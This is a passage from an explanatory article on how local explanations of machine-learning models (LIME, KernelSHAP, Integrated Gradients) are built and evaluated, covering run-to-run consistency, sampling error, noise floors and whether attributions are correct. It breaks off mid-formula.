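# Evaluating local explanations: consistency, correctness and tuned hyperparameters

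## What a local explanation is and which choices produce it

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave its output for one particular input. If a bank's model gives a loan application a low score, a local explanation might list a short credit history as the main thing that lowered the score and a steady income as something that raised it. Most research on local explanations deals with attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Other forms include counterfactuals (a change to the input that would have changed the output) and exemplars (comparable cases), which Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) mention in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

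People want local explanations for models such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, which are usually called black boxes because they carry out so many operations that nobody can read the reasons for an output off their parameters. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of unseen posts right. But an attribution for one post gave credit to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data that its accuracy score could not reveal. This inference holds only if the attribution is right about the classifier, which is hard to establish.

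### Model, input and attribution

A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a single number f(x), which for a classifier is the score or probability of one class. An attribution is a list φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d), where φᵢ is the contribution of feature i to f(x). Many methods also need a baseline x′, the value or set of reference inputs that stands in for a feature treated as absent.

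A global explanation, by contrast, describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. In the linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, the coefficient βᵢ is a global explanation because it is the same for every input. Chen and colleagues point out that a reasonable local attribution is βᵢxᵢ, the amount that feature i adds for a given input. This implicitly compares xᵢ with zero. One could also compare it with the average and report βᵢ(xᵢ − average). Suppose a credit model adds 2 points per year of employment and the average applicant has 8 years. An applicant with 5 years then gets an attribution of +10 when compared with zero and −6 when compared with the average.

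### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in the same paper. LIME treats f as a black box and only needs to query it. Even a complicated function may be roughly linear close to x, so LIME fits a simple linear model there, called a surrogate, and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

1. Perturb x. LIME first rewrites the input in terms a person can follow, such as which words a text contains or which patches of similar pixels an image contains. It then makes many altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
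2. Query the model, recording f(z) for every altered copy z.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to x, using a kernel such as π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a sparse linear model g that makes the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², small while using at most K features. The original version selects the K features with Lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimates their weights by least squares.
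5. Report the coefficients of g as the attribution.

The public LIME code treats tabular data slightly differently, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains in detail. By default, the code divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. It then draws 5,000 samples by choosing a random bin for each feature and a value inside that bin, ignoring any correlation between features. For each feature, the surrogate's input is only whether the sample falls in the same bin as x. Each coefficient therefore applies to a range, such as "feature 3 between 1.5 and 7.8", rather than a single value.

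Closeness also depends on how many features place a sample in the same bin as x. A sample just across a bin boundary is therefore as far from x on that feature as one at the other end of the scale. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as √(0.75d). At that width, a sample that falls outside x's bin on every feature still has a weight of e^(−2/3), about half the weight of a sample that matches on all of them. The fit is only loosely local, because it draws on samples from the whole range of the data.

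### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The other main family borrows from game theory. The Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work. Employee i's marginal contribution to S is the extra profit when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). That amount varies with who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the d employees could arrive:

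φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of members of S.

When explaining a model, the features are the employees and the model's output is the profit. A model normally cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose how to define v(S). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the simplest rule Baseline Shapley. Under this rule, v(S) is the output of f when the features in S keep their values from x and all others take theirs from the baseline x′.

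For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the four mixtures give f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 2. Switching x₁ from its baseline value to its input value first raises the output from 0 to 1, and switching x₂ then raises it from 1 to 2. In the other order, switching x₂ adds nothing and switching x₁ then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a Shapley value of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and x₂ a value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Shapley values always sum to f(x) − f(x′), which is 2 here because the baseline output is 0. The term x₁ contributes one unit, which is credited entirely to x₁. The product x₁·x₂ contributes the other, which neither feature could have produced alone, and the method splits it equally between them.

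Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on Shapley values. They defined v(S) as the expected output of the model given the known values of the features in S. Because that expectation is hard to estimate, they suggested approximating it by drawing the features outside S independently of those in S. They also proved that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

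The theorem is sound, but it does not determine v. Sundararajan and Najmi list many versions of v already in use, which give very different answers, and conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is harsh, since the result does settle how to average the contributions once v is given.

Exact calculation requires the value of all 2^d subsets of the d features, more than a million when d = 20. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, avoids this by fitting a linear model to the outputs of the mixtures, much as LIME does. It weights a mixture with s features present by (d − 1)/[C(d, s)·s·(d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With four features, the weights are 1/4 for subsets of one, 1/8 for subsets of two and 1/4 for subsets of three, so mixtures with few or nearly all features present get the most weight. LIME's weights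 instead fall as more features change. The formula gives the empty and full sets infinite weight, so KernelSHAP requires the surrogate to match the model exactly at the baseline and at x.

In the example above, that leaves only two mixtures to fit, with equal weights. Without the constraint, the regression would give x₁ a coefficient of 1 and x₂ a coefficient of 0, but the two must sum to 2. The regression splits the missing unit equally between them, which again gives 1.5 and 0.5.

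For larger problems, KernelSHAP draws a random sample of subsets, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and solves the same constrained regression on the sample. Covert and Lee (2020) noted in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the original method gave no estimate of its uncertainty and no guidance on how many subsets to draw. According to *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, a comparison of LIME and SHAP, the official software stops by default at 2d + 2,048 subsets for d features. That is enough to enumerate every subset for up to 11 features; with more, the user gets an estimate.

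### Gradient methods

If f is differentiable, its gradient at x can serve as a local explanation, since it gives the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in each feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to x and multiplies each component by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Its attributions, like Baseline Shapley values, add up to f(x) − f(x′). *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method of the same name for image classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of x and averages their gradients, which makes the resulting picture less speckled.

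The table shows the results of these methods for f = x₁ + x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0) where a method needs one. The LIME row comes from a weighted linear fit to the four mixtures, each used once, with the default tabular kernel width.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | slope of f at x |
| SmoothGrad, many samples | 2 | 1 | average slope around x |
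| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 0.5 | change from the baseline, along a straight line |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | change from the baseline, averaged over orders |
| LIME-style fit | 1.58 | 0.58 | coefficients of the best weighted linear fit |

The LIME-style surrogate also has an intercept of −0.34, so at x it returns about 1.83, while f(x) is 2. A linear function cannot reproduce the product term, and LIME does not require the surrogate to equal f(x) at x.

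The arithmetic in every row is correct. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value match here, but they can differ. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". After surveying 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind rests on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with or which neighbourhood counts as local, and that its numbers have meaning only relative to those assumptions.

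### Explanation, evaluation and model hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before a procedure runs. Judging an explanation involves training the model, explaining it and scoring the explanation, and each of these three procedures has its own hyperparameters. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) sorts earlier studies by which procedure's hyperparameters they varied.

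Explanation hyperparameters are settings of the explainer, the algorithm that produces the attribution. Examples include LIME's kernel width, the baseline in Integrated Gradients, the number of subsets in KernelSHAP and the noise level in SmoothGrad. For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues chose noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values by looking at the resulting images, and noted that the ideal level depends on the input.

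Evaluation hyperparameters are the settings of the test used to evaluate an explanation. A common test removes features in order of their attributed importance and records how quickly the model's output drops. The evaluator must choose how many features to remove at each step, what to replace them with, and how to summarize the resulting curve as one score.

Model hyperparameters are set before the model makes a prediction to explain. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) studied several of them, including the choice of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights), the initialisation of those weights and the activation function. These settings determine the trained model, which then produces both the prediction and the information used to explain it.

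The effect of changing one of these choices depends on which group it belongs to. A new optimiser yields a different model, for which a perfect explainer might return a different attribution. A new kernel width leaves the model unchanged, so any change in the attribution comes from the explainer. A new replacement value in a removal test changes only the score, not the model or the attribution. The groups are easy to mix up because the same object can appear in two of them. For example, a black image can be both the baseline that Integrated Gradients starts from and the replacement for the pixels removed in a test.

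### The missing label

Ribeiro and colleagues could measure their classifier's accuracy at 94% because every post was labelled with the name of its newsgroup, and they could compare each prediction with that label. An explanation of a black box usually has no label to compare it with. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes this as a contradiction. Ideally, each input would come with the true importance of every feature to the model's output, but if anyone could extract those values from the model, it would not be a black box and would not need an explainer.

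The inventors of these methods had trouble evaluating them from the start. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they compared SmoothGrad with competing methods by eye on 200 images. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would separate a faulty attribution from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the input, so they based their design on axioms instead of experiments.

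The lack of labels also makes an explanation method's settings hard to choose. An engineer can choose a model hyperparameter by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out labels best, but no such procedure exists for a kernel width or a baseline. Wickstrøm and colleagues make the same complaint about the tests, whose settings researchers tend to pick by their own judgement or copy from earlier papers.

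Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, say it is still unclear exactly what LIME and local Shapley values estimate outside linear and additive models. Even for a model as transparent as x₁ + x₁·x₂, the formula doesn't determine whether the attributions to x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) should be 2 and 1 or 1.5 and 0.5. That depends on what the attributions are meant to measure.

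## Consistency: what is repeated, what should agree, and how much sampling noise there is

Researchers often compare explanations with each other because they have no ground truth to check them against. If an explainer attributes a loan refusal to a short credit history in one run and to a low income in the next, with the same model and the same application, the applicant has little reason to act on either explanation. These checks have many names, including consistency, stability, robustness and sensitivity. Authors use the same name for different checks, so it is safer to distinguish them by what changes between one explanation and the next.

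| What changes | What stays the same | Common names | What a difference can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the explainer | model, input, explainer, settings | consistency, reiteration similarity | sampling error |
| Input, by a small amount | model, explainer, settings | stability, robustness, sensitivity, continuity | a noisy explainer, or a model that behaves differently nearby |
| Explainer | model, input | disagreement problem | methods that measure different things, or an error in one of them |
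| Model, by retraining | training data, input, explainer | model-induced variation | models that work differently |

If only the seed changes, any difference between two explanations is noise. If the input, the explainer or the model changes, the attributions could differ even if both are correct, so a difference is not necessarily a fault. Some authors also call an explainer consistent when inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, which is closer to a test of correctness.

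### Repeated runs on one input

The simplest measure reruns the explainer and adds up how far each attribution moves. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, define the inconsistency of an explainer at x as

inconsistency(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ ‖φ⁽⁰⁾(x) − φ⁽ʲ⁾(x)‖₁,

where φ⁽⁰⁾ is one explanation, the φ⁽ʲ⁾ are m reruns with other seeds, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences over the features. They argue that if one input yields several very different explanations, probably none of them is correct. They used the measure to ask whether explanations are noisier for one sex or race than for another, and found a significant difference in 1 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and explainer. That is no more than chance would produce at the usual 5% level.

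People often see only a short list of top features, and *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced a measure for such lists. It belongs to LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework), a Python toolkit for scoring LIME and SHAP explanations. Let Φ(g) be the set of features that explanation g includes. The Jaccard similarity of two explanations is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

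J(g, g′) = |Φ(g) ∩ Φ(g′)| / |Φ(g) ∪ Φ(g′)|.

Reiteration similarity is the average of J over all pairs among R explanations of the same input:

reiteration similarity(x) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] Σ_{r<s} J(g_r, g_s).

Two lists of four features with three in common contain five distinct features, so they score 3/5 = 0.6. The LEAF experiments explained each of 100 inputs 50 times, for four datasets and six kinds of classifier. On a dataset with 10 features, few enough to calculate SHAP values exactly, SHAP gave the same list every time. On datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, the experiments no longer showed SHAP to be more stable than LIME in general. Explanations of neural networks and support vector machines varied most.

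Reiteration similarity ignores the size, sign and order of the attributions, and its scale depends on the length of the list. Two random lists of four features out of ten score 0.27 on average, while two random lists of eight score 0.67. LEAF used both lengths, so a score of 0.7 could be well above chance in one experiment and barely above it in another.

LEAF reports four quantities besides reiteration similarity. Conciseness is the number K of features in the list. Local fidelity is the agreement between the model f and the linear surrogate g on samples around x. Local concordance, max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|), measures their agreement at x itself. Prescriptivity measures how well g can advise on changing the class, by moving x to the nearest point where g predicts a change and checking whether f is close to its own boundary there. For one input from the 10-feature dataset, with K = 4, SHAP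 had higher concordance than LIME (0.95 against 0.78) but lower fidelity (0.38 against 0.76). The LEAF paper notes that its fidelity measure may favour LIME, which fits its surrogate to the same kind of samples.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, score the same pairs of runs in several ways, because a small change in the numbers can still reorder the features. Their measure of size is the Euclidean distance ‖φ − φ′‖₂. For the top k features they use the Jaccard distance, 1 − J. For the whole ranking they use rank-biased overlap, which compares the top feature, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, with most weight on the early comparisons:

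RBO = (1 − p) Σ_ℓ p^(ℓ−1) A_ℓ + p^d,

where A_ℓ is the share of features that the two top-ℓ lists have in common, ℓ runs from 1 to d, and p = 1 − 1/d. Identical rankings score 1.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the attribution per unit of change in the input, within a distance ε of x:

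L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε.

Max-sensitivity leaves out the division. In the version that Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, take from earlier work, it is

S(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂, over x′ with the same predicted class and no feature more than ρ away from x.

Dai and colleagues average ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ over several copies x′ made by adding random noise to x, instead of taking a maximum.

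An accurate explanation often has a local Lipschitz estimate above zero, because the model's slope itself changes with the input. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂ has gradient (1 + x₂, x₁), which we can use as the explanation. The gradient is (2, 1) at (1, 1) and (2.1, 1) at (1, 1.1), so moving the input by 0.1 changes the attribution by 0.1. This ratio is the same between any two points, so the local Lipschitz estimate is exactly 1 everywhere. An explainer with an estimate of 0 would report the same slope everywhere, which is wrong for this model.

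If a randomised explainer uses different seeds for x and x′, seed noise enters the numerator of the ratio, and dividing by a small distance magnifies it. For two inputs 0.01 apart, noise of 0.1 contributes 10 to the ratio even if the model is flat. Measuring continuity therefore requires fixing the seed or averaging over many runs.

Kiourti and colleagues object that a model may treat inputs with similar pixel values very differently. When they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image, the classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies, and at 0.06 it mislabelled 85%. They propose comparing x only with nearby inputs that get a similar score for the predicted class, and they trained a generative network for each image to produce such inputs. Their measure ranked the explainers in the same order on well-trained and badly trained models, whereas the order under max-sensitivity changed.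 The objection is sound, but the remedy is incomplete because two inputs can get the same score for different reasons. For example, the model x₁ + x₁·x₂ returns 2 at both (1, 1) and about (1.05, 0.905), but its gradient is (2, 1) at the first point and (1.905, 1.05) at the second.

A change of sign usually matters more than a change of size. Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, give the example of telling one loan applicant to raise their salary and a nearly identical applicant to lower it. They measure the mean absolute difference between the attributions of neighbouring inputs, and add a measure they call unidirectionality. For m explanations of one input, or of several close ones, it is

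Υ = [1/(m·d)] Σᵢ |Σⱼ sign(φᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)|.

If a feature gets a positive attribution in eight explanations out of ten and a negative one in two, it contributes |8 − 2|/10 = 0.6 to the average over features. A feature whose attribution has the same sign in all ten contributes 1.

### The disagreement problem

Different explainers can also contradict each other about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement and turned the answers into measures. The most basic one is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

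feature agreement = |top(φ, k) ∩ top(φ′, k)| / k.

Stricter versions count a feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. Popular explainers often disagreed by these measures, and practitioners resolved the disagreements with ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method.

More computation doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. The gradient and the Shapley values of x₁ + x₁·x₂ differ at (1, 1) even when both are computed exactly, because a gradient measures a slope and a Shapley value measures a share of the change from the baseline. The LEAF paper gives the same explanation for its conflicting top-four lists from LIME and SHAP. Disagreement is evidence of an error only when both explainers are supposed to estimate the same number. Even then, agreement is only weak evidence that the explanations are correct, since two methods can share a false assumption.

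### Run-to-run variation as sampling error

LIME always works from a random sample and KernelSHAP usually does, so their outputs are estimates, in the same way that the average height of 100 people is an estimate of the average height of a population. Statistics has a standard treatment for this. Run the explainer R times with independent seeds, and let φᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ be the attribution of feature i in run r and φ̄ᵢ the mean over the runs. The standard deviation between runs is

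sᵢ = √[ Σᵣ (φᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ − φ̄ᵢ)² / (R − 1) ],

and the standard error of the mean is

SEᵢ = sᵢ / √R.

Suppose a feature has a mean attribution of 0.30 over 25 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the mean is 0.10/√25 = 0.02, and an approximate 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.26 to 0.34. Halving the standard error to 0.01 would take 100 runs. The standard error applies only to the mean, so an attribution from a single run still has a standard deviation of 0.10.

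The best way to find out whether one feature matters more than another is to subtract their attributions within each run and compute the standard error of those differences, because errors within a run are often correlated. For example, KernelSHAP forces the attributions to add up to a fixed total, so if it overestimates one feature's attribution, it must underestimate the combined attribution of the others.

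The standard error estimates how far the mean of R runs is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many runs with the same model, input and settings. It does not account for anything that stays fixed across runs, such as the kernel width, the baseline or a systematic bias in the explainer. An experiment on LIME shows how much the standard error can leave out. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions. Within each region, three features determined the class. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region and counted how often each feature ranked in the top three.

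The selected features varied from run to run, but in three of the six regions LIME mostly chose features that the tree had used to divide the data and largely missed those that determined the class locally. A frequency based on 100 runs has a standard error of at most 0.05, so these counts were fairly precise and more runs would only have confirmed the preference. Changing the settings to sample from a narrower neighbourhood recovered the local features for the one point where Zhang and colleagues tried it on this forest.

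Repeating an expensive explainer 25 times is not always practical, and two lines of work estimate uncertainty from a single run instead. Covert and Lee derived such an estimate for KernelSHAP. They found that the original estimator has negligible bias, so its error comes mainly from variance. They reduced the variance by sampling each subset together with its complement, and proposed stopping once the largest standard deviation is small compared with the spread of the attributions.

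*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which replace the regression inside LIME and KernelSHAP with a Bayesian one. Each feature gets a credible interval, such as a 95% probability that its attribution lies between 0.26 and 0.34. Users can also estimate how many more samples they need to narrow the interval to a chosen width. The interval still refers to the best linear fit under the chosen weights. Hwang and colleagues note that the evaluation of these methods did not cover changes in rank, and two features with overlapping intervals can easily swap places.

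### Where the variation in SHAP comes from

Subset sampling is only one source of randomness in KernelSHAP. Another is the choice of background, the set of training rows usually used as the baseline. Many users draw about 100 rows at random, and a different draw gives a different explanation.

Hwang and colleagues compared two sources of disagreement between explanations, using four tabular datasets and five kinds of model. In one set of runs they kept the trained model and redrew the background five times. In another they kept the explainer's settings and retrained the model with new seeds. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, probably because a small dataset leaves more room for different models. Redrawing the background caused more on the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each. An organisation that wants steadier explanations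 would therefore have to work on the model for the small datasets and on the explainer for the large ones.

In one example from the smaller of two credit datasets, the model confidently predicted that an applicant was a bad risk. The top features in one run of the explainer were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account status and credit history. On the larger dataset, Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature for a transformer model differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The explainer had enough budget to evaluate all 1,024 subsets of the dataset's ten features, so the differences probably came from the background data rather than from sampling subsets. SHAP was perfectly repeatable with ten features in the LEAF experiments, which is compatible with this result if all the LEAF runs used the same background data.

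Hwang and colleagues conclude that Euclidean distance can hide instability between runs. They counted how many pairs of runs differed by more than a reference value obtained from a random model. Measured by Euclidean distance, the share rounded to 0% in the configurations they display. Measured by the top three features, it reached 49% for the transformer on Give Me Some Credit.

The two thresholds are not equally strict, however. For ten features, the formula gives a lowest distance threshold of about 0.125. With a random background, the average distance to an explanation that used the whole training set was 0.006 to 0.010, so a result near 0% was almost certain. For the top three, the lowest threshold is roughly 0.3, and replacing one feature gives a distance of 0.5, so the 49% means that about half of the pairs had different top threes. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the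 list as a ranking, but a smaller one for someone who looks at the values and sees that several features are nearly tied.

Averaging reduces this noise. If the explainer evaluates every subset, Shapley values are linear in the background, so the mean of five explanations with 100 random rows each equals one explanation with all 500 rows. Summarising the training data by cluster centres also made the runs agree better, but on Give Me Some Credit it moved the explanations three to eight times further from the full-background reference. A standard error computed from those runs would be small, but it would apply to a different quantity from the reference explanation. Uncertain predictions generally had more variable explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit the explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more, so a user can't rely on the model's confidence as a sign of stability.

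### The same problem in circuit discovery

Researchers have found similar noise when looking for circuits in language models. A circuit is a small set of connections that carries out a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The usual procedure scores every connection on many inputs, averages each connection's scores and keeps the connections with the highest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample.

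The effect of a connection can be computed exactly for one input and one altered version of it, so that number has no sampling error. Across inputs, its standard deviation was often about half its mean in GPT-2 small, an early language model. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The researchers then drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement (the bootstrap) and used each one to search for a circuit. The Jaccard similarity between circuits averaged 0.561 across three small models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this figure is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

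Part of the variation comes from the approximation and part from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, scored connections with a more accurate integral, and their circuits overlapped at least as much as before when they resampled the data. But in GPT-2 small, the differently phrased prompt templates for the verb task fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Méloux and colleagues had found that paraphrasing changed circuits fairly little, with a similarity of 0.799, but they did not paraphrase the verb task. If the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, a larger sample gives a more precise average of several mechanisms, and that average may describe none of them.

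### Patel's noise floor

Most studies of explanations change something and measure how much the attributions change. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows why such studies should also measure how much the attributions vary when nothing else changes. He trained a 200-tree random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and then froze it. He replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. With three equal-width bins, for example, he gave the forest an age of 29.2 for everyone under 41.3.

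Patel explained predictions for the same 120 held-out people in every condition, with three repeats for KernelSHAP and five for LIME. He gave LIME 5,000 perturbations and turned off its built-in binning, which would have binned age in the control condition too. KernelSHAP used 1,500 subsets and 40 background rows. For each explainer, the seed-noise floor is the median change in the age attribution between two runs on the original, unbinned data with different seeds.

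The table gives the median change caused by binning, divided by the same explainer's noise floor.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.23 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions, but LIME's raw change exceeded its floor in only two, both with three bins. When Patel expressed each attribution as a share of the total, LIME's change exceeded its floor in only one condition.

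Absolute changes are never negative, so noise in them cannot cancel out. If two runs have independent, roughly normal errors with standard deviation σ, the median gap between them is about 0.95σ even if nothing was changed. All twelve median changes were above zero, so without the noise floor they would all look like effects of binning. Explaining 12,000 people instead of 120 would measure the gap more precisely without reducing it, which would make a significance test against zero look more impressive.

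Patel compared binned and unbinned explanations at the same seed, so both used the same random perturbations and much of the noise cancelled. The noise floor is measured between different seeds. A ratio of 0.10 therefore shows that the effect of binning on LIME was too small to see by comparing one ordinary run with another, but binning may still have had an effect. To test whether binning shifts LIME's average attribution, one would take the signed difference at each seed, average it over many seeds for the same person and compute the standard error of that average.

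KernelSHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, explaining the forest with binned ages is exactly the same as explaining the original forest for a person with a binned age against a background with binned ages. The forest therefore received different inputs, and a correct explanation could change too. At most 5.8% of people switched class, yet between 45% and 94% kept their class while their KernelSHAP age attribution changed by more than the 95th percentile of the seed noise.

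LIME's smaller response has several possible causes, and the experiment cannot separate them. LIME's intercept can absorb a change in the output that Shapley values have to distribute among the features. A straight line fitted across several bins smooths out the steps between them. Noise may also hide an effect as large as KernelSHAP's, since LIME's noise was about five times KernelSHAP's when Patel expressed both noise levels as shares of the total.

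In Patel's results, the order of the features hardly changed. The median rank correlation with the original explanation never fell below 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100% in every condition. Hwang and colleagues found nearly the reverse on Give Me Some Credit, where the top features changed often even though the attributions changed little in size. Neither result can be generalized to SHAP as a whole, and Patel's covers only one feature, one dataset and one forest.

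The backgrounds may explain part of the contrast. Patel redrew KernelSHAP's subsets for each repeat, but he doesn't describe redrawing its 40 background rows. If those rows stayed the same, the KernelSHAP floor is too low for a user who draws a fresh background each time, and some of the smaller ratios, such as 2.4 and 3.4, might not hold if the floor included that variation.

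## Correctness, and why a consistent explanation can be wrong

Correctness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Many papers call it faithfulness or fidelity. Rerunning an explainer cannot measure correctness, because it only compares the explainer's outputs with each other. Judging whether an attribution is correct requires first specifying what it describes and which quantity it should report, and papers often do not do this.

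### The model or the world

Suppose a hospital sends pneumonia patients who also have asthma straight to intensive care, and fewer of them die because of the extra attention. A model trained on the hospital's records may learn to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. An attribution that gives asthma a negative number is correct about the model, but anyone who takes it as a medical finding will conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. An attribution that gave asthma a positive number would fit medical knowledge better, but it would be wrong about the model and would hide a dangerous defect.

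The same choice arises in calculating Shapley values. Suppose the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂, but x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data, and both average zero. At (1, 1), KernelSHAP's shortcut of drawing missing features independently gives attributions of (1, 0), with all the credit going to x₁. Under Lundberg and Lee's original definition, if we know that x₂ = 1, we also know that x₁ = 1, so either feature alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and each gets 0.5. An auditor checking which features the model uses needs (1, 0), but a scientist studying which measurements carry information about the output may prefer (0.5, 0.5).

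Researchers often use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% did this, for example to infer which phone features customers prefer. They then simulated data from linear formulas, trained black-box models on it and compared the attributions with the true effects. The attributions typically did not align with the true effects, even in sign, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. The mismatch occurred even when the model predicted well and the features were independent.

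Part of the mismatch arises because SHAP estimates how far a feature's value moves the prediction from the average, rather than how much each unit of the feature adds. The credit applicant with 5 years of employment, 3 fewer than average, correctly gets a Shapley value of −6 even though each year adds 2 points. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing the Shapley value by the feature's difference from its mean, which here gives −6/−3 = 2. Their remedies reduced the mismatch but did not remove it, and they advise researchers to use explanations only to propose hypotheses about data, and to test those hypotheses by other means.

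### Two correct answers for one model

Explanations of the same model can measure different quantities. For f = x₁ + x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient of (2, 1) and the zero-baseline Shapley values of (1.5, 0.5) are both correct. The gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in each input. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.01 raises the output from 2 to 2.02, and raising x₂ by the same amount raises it to 2.01. The Shapley values divide the output's whole change from the baseline, which is 2, between the two inputs. The gradient's components don't divide up this change, because they add up to 3.

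Either answer is wrong when used for the wrong purpose. Someone who took 0.5 as the slope for x₂ would predict half the real effect of a small change. Calling both numbers "importance" makes this mistake more likely. An attribution therefore has an error only relative to a stated quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Stating the estimand for Shapley values means naming the model, the input, the baseline and the rule for absent features. If θ is the true value of the estimand and φ is the attribution, the error is φ − θ.

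### What repetition can reveal

If two explanations give different values for the same quantity, they cannot both be right. For two attributions a and b,

|a − θ| + |b − θ| ≥ |a − b|,

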